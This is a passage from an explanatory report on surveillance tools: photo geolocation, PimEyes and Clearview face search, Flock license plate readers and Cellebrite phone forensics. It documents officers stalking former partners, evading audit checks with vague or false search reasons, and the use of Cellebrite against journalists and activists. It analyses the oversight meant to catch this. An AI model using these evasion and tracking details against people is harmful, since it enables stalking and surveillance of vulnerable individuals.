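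People can make new photos harder to locate. Shi and colleagues wrote software that edits small details in a photo to point to a similar-looking place elsewhere. It cut the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash located to within a kilometer from 25.7% to 3.8%. Attackers who asked for several guesses or ignored conflicting clues recovered some of the lost accuracy. The method also adds false details to a picture, which would make it unsuitable for journalists, and it can't change a photo that someone has already saved.

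### PimEyes and face search for the public

The large chatbot companies generally try to stop their models from identifying strangers by their faces. PimEyes, a face search engine founded in Poland, sells much of this capability to the public by subscription. Its basic plan cost about $30 a month when Hill tested it in 2022. She searched for a dozen colleagues, with their consent, and PimEyes found photographs of every one, including some they had never seen and some in which they wore sunglasses or a mask.

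PimEyes returns links instead of names and says it doesn't search social media sites, so it is less useful than Clearview for identifying someone whose photos appear only on Instagram. A searcher can still identify a woman whose picture is on her employer's website, since the page may give her name, workplace and town. In 2024, two Harvard students connected PimEyes to camera glasses and a language model to show that they could identify strangers on the street and sometimes find their home addresses. They did not release the code.

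PimEyes users have to confirm that they are searching for their own face or have permission, but Hill could search for her colleagues because nothing checked that the face was hers. The service's owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, has said that it finds websites, not people, and that users are responsible for what they do with it. He has also blocked searches for children's faces and access from 27 countries, including Russia, Iran and China, because he feared governments would use the service against protesters. Country blocks work better against ordinary users than against security services, which can route their searches through another country.

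Open access has also helped investigators whom Clearview would refuse. In 2023, the journalist Michael Colborne used PimEyes to look for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, a German militant group, who had been in hiding for about 30 years. He found recent pictures of a woman at a Berlin dance club who resembled her. Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024 and credited a tip from the public. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists investigative journalism among the benefits of geolocating photographs, but focuses mainly on doxxing, surveillance and threats to women.

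Because Clearview is restricted to police, a casual stalker still has to pay for a weaker face search service. That service has a smaller database and lacks the social media pages that most often carry a name, so the stalker may find nothing. The restriction does little to protect someone whose photograph appears with their name on an ordinary website.

### Officers with a login

Limiting who can buy these tools doesn't restrain an officer who already has access. Los Angeles police banned Clearview in November 2020 after BuzzFeed News told them that more than 25 employees had run nearly 475 searches, many of them during free trials. The reporters later found that people at about 1,800 public agencies had used or tried the app, in some cases without their superiors' knowledge. The settlement's rule on trials addresses this problem, because a department can't supervise an account it doesn't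 know about.

Approved accounts also need checks. In 2024, an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after his department found that he had used Clearview for personal searches, entering real case numbers to make them look legitimate. An administrator reviewing the account before a contract renewal noticed that he had run far more searches than his work could explain. The misuse came to light because someone compared the audit log with his cases, but one search for a former partner under a real case number would probably not have stood out. Officers have abused license-plate databases in similar ways.

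GeoSpy's limit of 350 searches a year would hinder mass searching, but an officer needs only one search to find a house. Quintin has called it a powerful tool for stalking by police, and wants public oversight and accountability for misuse before Los Angeles relies on it. A supervisor could at least require officers to put the original photograph in the case file, since a photograph is harder to fake than a case number.

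Rules that bind one department can also fail when another has the tool. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, cities that restrict face recognition, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. The neighbor's log would show an authorized officer with a genuine case, so an auditor would have to ask who requested the search to learn that a city had forbidden it.

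## License plate readers: police searches that must state a reason

An automated license plate reader is a camera that photographs every passing vehicle and stores its plate number with the time and place. Police can search these records to see where a car has been, or get an alert when it next passes a camera. As with GeoSpy and Clearview, the seller decides which agencies can buy access. But thousands of agencies have access, so whether the records are misused depends largely on individual officers.

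The best-known American network belongs to Flock Safety, which started in Atlanta in 2017. According to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), the company has about 140,000 active users and more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities. The cameras make 20 billion scans a month, or about 5,500 per camera per day. Homeowners' associations and shopping centers can also buy cameras and search their own footage.

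### How the cameras recognize a car

Langley (2026), Flock's chief executive, explains in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* how the company's software reads a plate. A machine-learning model trained on plate designs from all 50 states reads the characters, including the small or stacked letters that simpler software gets wrong, and gives each reading a confidence score. The system then compares the plate number and state with a hot list of wanted vehicles, such as stolen cars. It sends an alert only if the confidence score is high enough, and officers are supposed to check the plate by eye before they stop anyone.

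Police can also search without a plate number. Flock's "vehicle fingerprint" feature finds cars by their appearance, so a detective whose witness remembers a white minivan with bumper stickers can search for matching vans. This helps after a hit-and-run, but it also reveals the movements of everyone else who drives a similar van.

Langley reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but he counts only the errors that people reported. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars used in felonies over two years, and that the camera had misread the plate in 71% of them. At Langley's rate, that many alerts would almost certainly have contained no errors. The Roseville figures go back to about 2023, and the software may have improved since. But few cars are stolen, so even rare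 misreadings can outnumber the real matches.

Visual checks of the plate sometimes fail too. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera misread a 7 as a 2. Officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

### What an officer has to enter

An officer doesn't need a warrant to search the department's own cameras or those of agencies across the state or country that have agreed to share. Since December 2025, officers have had to choose at least one type of offense from a list (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). They have to add a written reason only if their department requires it or they choose "Other". Case numbers have also been optional, but Flock has said it will require them by the end of 2026.

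The system saves these entries in an audit log. Flock Safety says that it ties every search to a user and that nobody can simply erase the record afterward. But an officer who gives a false reason still gets the results.

### What police gain

Langley writes that Flock helps police solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. The Washington Post gives the company's figure as a million investigations that Flock helped support, a weaker claim because an investigation can fail. Neither figure shows how many of the cases police would have solved without the cameras. Some individual successes are impressive, such as one Langley has described in which police used Flock to stop a man who had abducted a girl in Tennessee.

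A more careful count comes from Austin, Texas, where the city council ordered an audit of a trial program. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers March to December 2024. Cameras made an estimated 75 million scans and found 13,122 matches with hot lists. As a result, police made 165 arrests, about one per 455,000 scans, and found one missing person. The auditors read all 286 forms that officers had filled in about stops and found no unjustified stops, though they relied on the officers' own descriptions. They did not compare Austin with a similar city or period without cameras, so the arrest count doesn't measure what the program added.

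The results were much less encouraging in Oak Park, Illinois. The village publishes regular reports on errors, and in a typical reporting period police released the driver because of bad data in at least a third of the stops prompted by a Flock alert, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). In 2025, the local oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful part in any investigation since 2022. Oak Park ended its contract that August. A small suburb may have few serious crimes for the cameras to help with, so its experience doesn't rule out larger benefits elsewhere.

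### Counting the misuse

The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, is suing the cities of Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their plate readers. In August 2026 it published a catalog of abuses. *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) put the total at more than 140 incidents, and a later version of the catalog lists 279. The firm's staff collect the cases from news reports and public records, and include only those involving fixed cameras that run all the time.

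The incidents in the total vary widely in kind and size. The firm classifies most of them as stalking, other personal or unexplained use, errors, or policy violations and improper sharing. The five officers whom police in Albany, Georgia, fired in July 2026 are counted as five entries, while more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by agencies outside California are counted as a single entry.

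The catalog can't give a rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many improper searches went unnoticed. Detection also varies from place to place. Jarrett (2026) reported in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that 57 of the 170 incidents listed in late August came from Georgia. Officers there may misuse the cameras more often, but Georgia also has a specific law against it and a state bureau that investigates such cases. The catalog's rapid growth is probably due more to new audits and press attention than to a sudden rise in stalking.

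In a narrower count, The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorized use. In 26 of these cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, the new partners of former partners, or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases. A month earlier, the company had said it knew of 15 incidents, according to Koebler (2026), *'I Saw a Shiny Thing'*.

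David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". That description is fair if 46 is the true total, which would be 0.03% of active users. But the ACLU (2026) objected that nobody knows whether the audits catch 95% of offenders or 5%. The true number would be about 48 at the higher rate and 920 at the lower.

### Officers accused and officers convicted

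In August 2026, police in Shively, Kentucky, arrested one of their own officers. Investigators allege that he ran 2,048 searches between January and May for two vehicles belonging to his former girlfriend, the mother of his child. She obtained a protection order after he allegedly threatened her, and 241 of the searches, about 12 a day, took place while it was in force. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reported that he gave a drug investigation as the reason, although she was not a suspect in one. Prosecutors charged him with official misconduct and unlawful access to a computer. As far as public reports show, no court has yet tested the allegations.

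In Georgia, Marci Bakely could not work out how her former boyfriend, the police chief of Braselton, kept learning where she had been. She searched her home for cameras and had mechanics check her car for trackers. In July 2024 he texted her that he had used Flock, a plate-reader system, and promised not to do it again. The logs later showed about 600 searches for her and her teenage daughter, and many of the searches for her were made between midnight and 4 a.m. When she asked for a restraining order in August 2025, a judge refused because she couldn't prove the stalking was continuing. State agents arrested the chief that November for stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers, but he died before trial.

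Other cases have ended in convictions. Victor Heiar, a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, used Flock to follow his estranged wife and learned where their children's day care was, which she had hidden from him out of fear. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months of probation. In California, a jury convicted a former deputy, Alexander Vanny, on ten charges, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. His offenses included much more than the plate searches, and prosecutors said he had also hidden a camera in a bathroom. Vanny's lawyer said he had photographed another man's plate out of concern for his former fiancée.

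The table shows how some of these cases, and others in the catalog, came to light. A defendant who pleads no contest accepts a conviction without admitting guilt.

| Place | Searches reported | Legal outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | Charged | Flock's automatic audit tool |
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | Charged; died before trial | He told the victim, who later went to court |
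| Niceville, Florida | 192 | Pleaded no contest; probation | Internal audit |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | Charged; resigned | Victims checked a public website |
| Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Arrested | Reporters noticed a pattern in the logs |

The Niceville officer told The Washington Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department misused the system and that audits were too rare. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender.

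### Who reads the logs

Journalists have done much of the auditing. In at least ten of the catalog's entries, the misuse came to light or the department acted after reporters asked questions or requested records. Victims have also found searches through Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released under public-records laws. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer learned from the site that he was allegedly tracking her. The police department placed him on leave and filed a criminal complaint.

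This kind of check works only where agencies release useful logs. Flock Safety lets agencies remove search reasons and case numbers from public copies, because officers sometimes enter sensitive details of active investigations. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave outsiders with less to check. When the Wisconsin Examiner reviewed logs from Waukesha County, the case number column was blank. The sheriff's department replied that its policy required officers to document Flock use in their reports.

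Internal reviewers have more information, but not always the time or independence to use it. The Institute for Justice (2026) argues from its Norfolk lawsuit that an understaffed department can't audit its officers effectively. In Milwaukee, the detective assigned to investigate another officer's misuse of Flock has now been charged with misusing it himself. The username in a log also may not show who ran the search. Prosecutors in Indianapolis accuse an officer of using a colleague's login to track his former wife more than 1,000 times.

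The stated reasons are often too vague to help a reviewer. In Norfolk, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of the searches in the local police department's logs had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. Most of these searches may have been legitimate, but a reviewer can't easily pick out the improper ones among thousands of vague entries.

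### The chance of catching an officer

Suppose that a department reviews a randomly chosen share *p* of its searches and that a reviewer recognizes a false reason with probability *q*. Each improper search then has a chance *pq* of exposing the officer. If the searches are independent, the chance of catching an officer who makes *n* improper searches is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

If the department reviews 2% of searches and a reviewer recognizes one false reason in ten, *pq* is 0.002. These values are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the number of searches.

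| Improper searches | Chance of catching the officer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 241 | 38% |
| 600 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

An officer who looks up a former partner five times would almost certainly go undetected. This may be one reason so many known cases involve hundreds or thousands of searches. It also makes the known cases a poor guide to ordinary misuse, because someone may need only a few searches to find a woman's new home.

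Even if the department reviewed every search, reviewers who still recognized only one false reason in ten would catch the officer with five searches just 41% of the time. The department would do as well by reviewing a fifth of the searches and recognizing half of the false reasons. In a department as busy as Norfolk's, that would mean checking about 63 searches a day instead of 315. Better evidence for each search, such as a case number that the reviewer looks up, can therefore save a lot of work.

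Real searches are not independent. An officer who always enters the same plausible reason may fool a reviewer every time. But a reviewer who sorts the log by plate number would notice 2,000 searches for one person's cars, whatever reasons the officer had entered. In Shively, the alleged searches ended in May but nobody flagged them until August, so it seems nobody had sorted the log this way.

Hot lists are harder to monitor for misuse, because one entry can produce alerts for weeks. Koebler reports that a Florida deputy put the plate of a woman he had met on the set of a television show on a hot list, then sped after her, nearly causing a head-on collision, and pulled her over. His department used a different company's system, Guardian. By the formula above, a random review would have had a 0.2% chance of catching the entry. Austin requires a written form for every plate an officer wants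 to add to its own list, and approved 20 of 27 requests during the audit period. With so few requests, a department can check every one.

### Searches the cameras' owners did not approve

A search can also comply with the searching agency's rules but break those of the town that owns the camera. In May 2025, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion. The Institute for Justice says he did so at the request of her abusive partner. An expert quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that an out-of-state abortion investigation and immigration searches had used cameras in states that forbid such use. After an outside agency searched one department's data, its police chief said he hadn't known the department had joined the nationwide network.

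The most common complaint has been about immigration searches. More than 140 agencies searched the cameras in Dayton, Ohio, for immigration-related reasons over several years, although city policy did not allow it. In Richmond, Virginia, an administrator gave access to an analyst from the federal firearms bureau, who then broke the police department's rules by running immigration searches. Federal agents have also asked local officers to run searches on their behalf, much as police in San Francisco and Austin asked neighboring forces to run face searches.

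Some searches have targeted critics of the police. The catalog lists an analyst and an officer in Akron, Ohio, who tracked a prominent activist and gave "activist recording" as the reason, and allegations that police in Lenexa, Kansas, tracked the author of a critical newspaper column. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found hundreds of searches related to political protests between December 2024 and October 2025. Some of these may have concerned crimes at the protests, but that is hard to judge from a short reason. EFF has also reported that police searched plate records to check whether families lived in the right school district, a use that a town buying cameras to find stolen cars may never have considered.

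Camera owners can do little to check an outsider's reason for a search because they don't have the searching officer's case file. Dave Maass of EFF told the Wisconsin Examiner that a single search can cover hundreds or thousands of local networks. Austin avoided much of this problem by refusing other agencies direct access and requiring them to request records on a form, explain the purpose and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Only three agencies did so in nine months, for cases of trafficking, car theft and arson, and police said others had been unwilling or unable to complete the process. The policy protects drivers, but it may also have deprived investigators of some useful leads.

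Even Austin's auditors worried about Flock's rights to the data, because the contract let the company keep and distribute anonymous data permanently without defining what information it had to remove. They thought that other police forces might eventually use the remaining data to identify drivers. Contracts can be stricter. Braga (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* that Connecticut's contract bars Flock from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement.

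### Blocked words, fixed lists and case numbers

Flock first tried to stop forbidden searches by examining the reasons officers typed. Colwell told California police in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that a search containing a blocked keyword returns no data. According to the ACLU, officers soon learned they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Flock then introduced the fixed list of offenses. The list makes logs easier to sort, but it also shows dishonest officers which reasons are acceptable. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic and labeled his searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

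In August 2026, Flock announced that it would let towns limit the sharing of their cameras to offenses they choose, such as car theft but not immigration violations. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* noted that the company had not explained how this would stop an officer from lying about the offense.

Compulsory case numbers should work better, because a supervisor can compare the number with a case file. Jay Stanley, an ACLU analyst, told The Washington Post that they would make lying harder in a department "well-managed enough to care". But the Evansville officer who misused Clearview entered real case numbers. Flock will also let officers skip the requirement in emergencies and will flag those searches for review, which only helps if a supervisor reads them. Austin found that some of its officers had left out case numbers that department policy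 required. The city then made officers choose a reason from a list and asked Flock to make the case number compulsory.

### Automatic flags and shorter records

The most promising of Flock's changes is Audit Assistance, a tool released in April 2026 that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. It flagged the Kentucky officer on a Monday, and he was in custody by Tuesday. Flock also credits it with exposing the five officers in Albany, Georgia. More than a third of customers had adopted it by August, and Flock said it would require all police customers to use it by the end of the year. The company also plans to suspend accounts automatically when their activity looks abnormal, so that a stalker can't keep searching while a supervisor investigates.

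These arrests show that the tool can catch officers who run many improper searches, but the ACLU points out that nobody has independently tested it. A useful test would plant improper searches in a log and measure how many the tool finds and how many honest officers it flags. A few improper searches spread over several months would probably be the hardest to detect.

Flock has also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven. Langley says more than 90% of searches without a full plate number already take place within a week, so investigators should lose fairly little. Detectives will be able to save particular records longer as evidence. The ACLU called the shorter period a possible step forward, but it would prefer 48 hours and fears the exception could make the limit meaningless if police can save everything they search. Watford reports that existing customers can keep their current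 periods. Among the cities that Austin's auditors compared, Dallas kept records for 30 days and San Antonio for two years.

A shorter retention period would protect a woman whose former husband looks her up for the first time, because he could see only the past week's records. It would do much less against an officer who searches every night and keeps his own notes.

### State laws and warrants

Thirteen states require police to audit their use of plate readers, and at least eight make misuse a crime, according to The Washington Post. Idaho has no specific offense for misuse. A sheriff there searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general decided he could not prove a crime, and the sheriff later left office without being charged. A specific law would make such cases easier to prosecute, though someone would still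 have to discover the misuse.

The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before they search the database. Of these remedies, only a warrant would require an outsider to assess the evidence before the officer sees the results. An officer could still lie to a judge, but he would have to do so under oath and invent more than a one-word reason. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology companies, argues that a warrant would delay officers when time matters most. An exception for emergencies would partly address that objection. Police could also keep receiving alerts about stolen cars without a warrant and need one only to look up where somebody has been.

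TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that Flock supports state regulation but opposes a warrant requirement. Langley has said it isn't the company's job "to police the police". Flock also argues that bad officers would behave as badly without its technology and be less likely to get caught. Some would find other methods, and several of the accused allegedly also used hidden cameras or tracking devices. But the Braselton chief worked 15 miles from Bakely's home, and following her in person for 13 months would have been much harder than typing her plate number at night.

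Some cities have acted without waiting for better controls. Milwaukee took away most officers' access after the stalking charges there, and Lufkin, Texas, disabled all its Flock cameras after a grand jury indicted an officer accused of more than 10,000 improper searches. Los Angeles, Tempe and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have canceled their contracts. The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a second database, which lists local governments that have canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts since the start of 2025.

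## Cellebrite: phone forensics used on suspects and on activists

A phone can hold years of its owner's messages, photographs, searches and movements. Cellebrite, a company founded in Israel, sells police tools to copy and examine phones. It has more than 7,000 customers. In *Response Requested*, Gee (2026), the company's chief marketing officer, said its products support nearly 3 million investigations a year. Its competitors include Magnet Forensics of Canada and MSAB of Sweden.

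Cellebrite's tools are used for digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from devices, files, accounts and networks. The user must have the phone in hand, which rules out most stalkers and makes searching a whole population impractical. But police can seize the phone of almost anyone they arrest, and in some countries they also take phones from people they have only called in for questioning.

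### From a seized phone to a report

An examiner first gets into the phone, either with the owner's passcode or with software that gets past the lock, and then copies its contents. Cellebrite's UFED products can do both steps. The copy may contain chats, photos, saved passwords, location history and sometimes files that the owner tried to delete, according to *From Protest to Peril* by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

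A program such as Cellebrite's Physical Analyzer then indexes the copy. Apps store data differently, so the program converts the files into records in a common format, such as a message with a sender, a recipient and a time. The examiner can then search all the apps at once for a name, or list everything the phone recorded on a particular night. The examiner exports the relevant items as a report for detectives, prosecutors and the court.

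### Sorting pictures, contacts and chats

Machine learning is most useful after an examiner has copied a phone's contents, which may include tens of thousands of pictures and messages. An image classifier scores each picture for categories such as weapons, drugs or nudity, so the examiner can look at the highest-scoring ones first. Physical Analyzer has such a classifier. Magnet's competing product, Axiom, also flags chats in which an adult may be grooming a child.

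Suppose a hypothetical phone holds 60,000 pictures, 60 of which show abuse, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. The examiner gets 54 correct flags and about 1,199 wrong ones, and has to look at about 2% of the collection instead of all of it. Only about 4% of the flags are correct, but that does little harm if a person checks every flagged picture. The six missed pictures matter more, since one of them may show a child whom the police haven't identified.

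Cellebrite's Pathfinder combines data from several phones and maps who was in contact with whom. People whose phones the police have never examined can appear on the map because their messages are on friends' phones. This helps detectives identify the supplier behind several street dealers, and a security service could use it the same way to identify a protest organizer.

In February 2025, Cellebrite added a language model that summarizes chats to Guardian, its service for storing and sharing evidence. The company quoted a detective in Pennsylvania who said the feature had translated and summarized suspects' messages and helped connect porch package thefts to an international crime ring. A summary can leave out a message that clears somebody or present a joke as a plan, so detectives need to read the original chat before they act on a summary.

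Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* warns that such tools could map opposition movements, expose journalists' sources and implicate innocent people through errors. These fears are reasonable, though the misuse documented so far has involved much simpler methods, with police copying phones and, in the Russian case, searching them for names and phrases.

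### What investigators gain

Cellebrite's 2025 annual filing, quoted in Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026), lists child exploitation, homicide, human trafficking and financial crime among the cases its police customers typically handle. In a child-abuse case, the suspect's phone may contain images of the abuse and messages to the victim, and may lead police to children who have never reported anything. In 2022, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination. Faster sorting could shorten the wait for victims and for suspects whom the evidence would clear.

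Speed can matter in other cases too. In July 2024, the FBI used Cellebrite software to get into the phone of the man who had shot Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Agents urgently needed to know whether he had accomplices, and Bloomberg reported that getting in took 40 minutes.

Gee's figure of 3 million is the number of investigations, and we don't know how many of them the phone evidence helped to solve. Not all of them involve serious crimes. The American research group Upturn reported in 2020 that US police had used phone-forensics tools in cases of shoplifting, graffiti and marijuana possession as well as murder.

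### Serbia: spyware on a journalist's phone

In February 2024, Serbian police took Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, to a station after what looked like a routine traffic stop. Officers asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, its mobile data and Wi-Fi were off. He knew this could be a sign of hacking, so he asked Amnesty International's Security Lab to examine it.

Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports that traces on Milanov's phone showed someone had unlocked it with a Cellebrite product and installed spyware while the police had it. The spyware, which Amnesty named NoviSpy, can collect personal data and remotely switch on the microphone or camera. The police had not asked him for his passcode, told him about a search or given a legal basis for one.

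For *Serbia* (2024), Amnesty International examined the devices of two dozen activists and journalists and interviewed 41 people, 13 of whom the authorities had targeted directly. It found that someone had installed NoviSpy, or tried to, on the phones of Milanov and at least three activists. In at least two cases, the installation depended on first unlocking the phone with Cellebrite's product. The second phone belonged to Nikola Ristić, an environmental activist.

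The evidence against the Serbian state is strong. The spyware communicated with servers in Serbia, and one sample connected to internet addresses associated with the BIA, the country's security agency. The spyware reached several people's phones while they were at interviews with the BIA or the police. The Serbian government did not comment.

Cellebrite replied that its software doesn't install malware or carry out real-time surveillance. Amnesty had not accused it of either, but had reported that the authorities used Cellebrite's product to unlock the phones and another program to spy on them.

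Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate. On February 25, 2025, it announced that it had found it "appropriate to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers", but did not name the agencies. By then, Amnesty had found more cases. A student activist whom it calls "Vedran" had switched off his phone and handed it to officers at a police station, and logs showed that they had used UFED to unlock it, according to excerpts in Business and Human Rights Centre's *Serbia*. The Centre also recorded that Amnesty had evidence of at least two further cases and had concluded that the misuse continued after its December report.

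### Jordan: copying a whole phone to look for one account

Citizen Lab examined four phones that the Jordanian authorities had seized from activists and later returned. Two iPhones had records of a connection to a device whose identifier also appears in files with Cellebrite's digital signature. A third had a crash log containing the company's name. The fourth, an Android phone, had traces of an app named in other signed Cellebrite files. This evidence is good grounds for Citizen Lab's "high confidence" that police had used Cellebrite's tools on all four.

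The researchers also obtained court records from three prosecutions. In one, police suspected a young activist of using Facebook to criticize the treatment of protesters. To proceed, they needed to know only whether the seized phone was logged in to a particular account, but they copied all the data they could get. They found no trace of the account. Screenshots in the court file show an open tab labeled "Passwords" and a summary page with counts of the phone's images, emails and passwords.

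The other two court files are weaker evidence that police copied data. In a citizen journalist's case, the police tried to use Cellebrite but could not get past the passcode. In another activist's case, they reported that they could not proceed with either of two devices. Citizen Lab concludes that police extracted data in all seven cases, but the records it describes support this in only five. The failed attempts still show whom the police wanted to search.

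Cellebrite's spokesperson did not deny the findings and said the company does not comment on specific cases. According to *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*, the company promised "immediate disablement" wherever evidence confirmed that a customer had used its products to violate human rights or break local law, but did not commit to investigating Jordan.

### Kenya: one politician's phone

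In July 2025, Kenyan police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, and seized several of his devices. When police returned the devices in September, his Samsung phone no longer required a password. He says he never gave them the password. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports that the phone contained traces, dated to one or two days after his arrest, of the same app the researchers had found in Jordan.

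This is persuasive evidence that police used Cellebrite on the phone, and the missing password supports it. But the traces come from one phone and don't show what the police copied or read. Citizen Lab says only that Cellebrite "could have enabled" a full extraction. Cellebrite acknowledged the researchers' letter but did not comment, and Business and Human Rights Centre's *Cellebrite (part of Sun Corporation) has not responded* records that the company did not answer that group either.

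Citizen Lab also lists reported uses of Cellebrite against journalists in Botswana and Myanmar, protesters in Hong Kong, and environmental activists in Honduras. It notes that these reports come from others and lack forensic confirmation.

### Russia: used after the contracts ended

Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it was ending sales to Russia. On May 31, Russian security officers took the opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St. Petersburg, and investigators seized his devices. A court later sentenced Pivovarov, the former director of the pro-democracy group Open Russia, to four years in prison for running an "undesirable" organization. He left Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

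Citizen Lab found that Pivovarov's iPhone had connected to a Cellebrite device on or around June 17, 2021. The identifier was the same as in Jordan. Pivovarov also had a copy of the Interior Ministry's forensic report, which names the Cellebrite products its experts used. The Russian case is the best documented because the police confirmed in writing what the researchers had found on the phone.

The ministry's experts searched for the name of his organization, for political topics and for people such as his partner and Anastasiya Burakova, then a human-rights lawyer at Open Russia. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence later tried to break into Burakova's accounts. Citizen Lab suspects that data from the phone may have helped them choose targets, though they could have chosen Burakova without it because she was a well-known opposition figure.

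| Country | What researchers examined | Evidence of Cellebrite's use | Legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Devices of two dozen people | Traces on several phones, some with spyware installed afterward | None given to Milanov |
| Jordan | Four phones and three court files | Traces on all four phones; one completed copy and one failed attempt in the court files | Cybercrime law in five of seven cases |
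| Kenya | One politician's devices | Traces of one app on one phone | Search warrant; firearms charges |
| Russia | One activist's devices and the ministry's report | Traces on an iPhone and written confirmation | Law on "undesirable" organizations |

### When protest is the crime

Gee writes that Cellebrite licenses its products only for "legally authorized uses". The company has also said that customers need a warrant or the phone owner's consent. These terms prohibit what happened to Milanov, since the police gave no legal basis for opening his phone.

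They work much less well in Jordan. A 2023 law there criminalizes sharing "fake news" about national security and provoking "sedition or strife", with up to three years in prison for the second offense. Prosecutors brought 2,928 cases in about a year under the article that covers fake news and defamation. One of the people whose phones Citizen Lab examined was fined about $7,000 for posts criticizing Arab governments' policies toward Israel. An officer could truthfully have stated "criminal investigation" as the purpose of that search.

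Russian investigators could have said the same of Pivovarov. Kenyan authorities first accused Mwangi of terrorism and money laundering, then charged him under a firearms law after international protests. His case was still open when Citizen Lab published its findings in February 2026. A license that requires only that a case exist would not distinguish these men from murder suspects.

Police can also use a genuine criminal case as a pretext to gather information about activists. Amnesty spoke to nine Serbian activists whose phones and computers police had searched to help prosecutors decide whether to charge them. The searches appeared lawful, but the activists suspected that the police mainly wanted to learn about their contacts and plans. Police detained or questioned at least 33 people during the protests of August 2024, and prosecutors had formally charged none of them by December.

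Citizen Lab argues that Cellebrite should look beyond legal procedure and ask whether a prosecution complies with international human-rights law. This would require the company to judge other countries' laws, which companies are usually reluctant to do. But Gee already goes beyond the license terms by calling the targeting of journalists, activists or political opposition a "direct violation" of the company's mission. Cellebrite could write that into its contracts, for example by forbidding customers from using its tools to investigate peaceful speech.

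Some cases would still be hard. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) describes how Manchester police searched the phones of people suspected of direct action, which can include trespass or criminal damage, offences that most democracies prosecute. A rule protecting all activists would shield someone who wrecked a factory, but an exception for everyone suspected of an offence would leave almost nobody in Jordan protected.

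### Choosing customers

Every year, Cellebrite reviews the countries it sells to, using measures of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Since 2021, an ethics and integrity committee has advised its board. The company says it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. If so, it has given up a good deal of business and probably prevented some misuse.

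Outsiders can't test this, because Cellebrite hasn't published the criteria or explained individual decisions. In a letter about Kenya, Citizen Lab (2026) asked whether the committee assesses customers before a sale, whether it investigates reports of abuse and how many customers it has penalized. Cellebrite had cited the committee as evidence of its commitment to human rights but had not answered these questions.

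Vetting is also difficult when an agency gets the tool through a third party. Norway's foreign ministry donated UFED equipment to Serbia's interior ministry, and the UN agency UNOPS managed the purchase. Norway called the reports of misuse "alarming" and said that such misuse, if confirmed, would violate the agreed purpose of its support. Amnesty concluded that neither Norway nor UNOPS had properly assessed the risks beforehand, and that Cellebrite had not done enough either. In Hong Kong, police reportedly kept getting Cellebrite products and updates through resellers after the company stopped selling there.

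If Cellebrite refuses to supply a whole country, such as Kenya, the police officers who investigate child abuse there lose the tool along with those who arrested Mwangi. In Serbia, Cellebrite cut off only the "relevant customers", which may have spared units that had done nothing wrong. However, an agency without a license might send phones to one that still had one. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called the decision a critical first step and urged the company to overhaul its checks before restoring anyone's access. Government export licenses are a separate control that applies to some surveillance products before they leave the country.

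### Cutting off a customer

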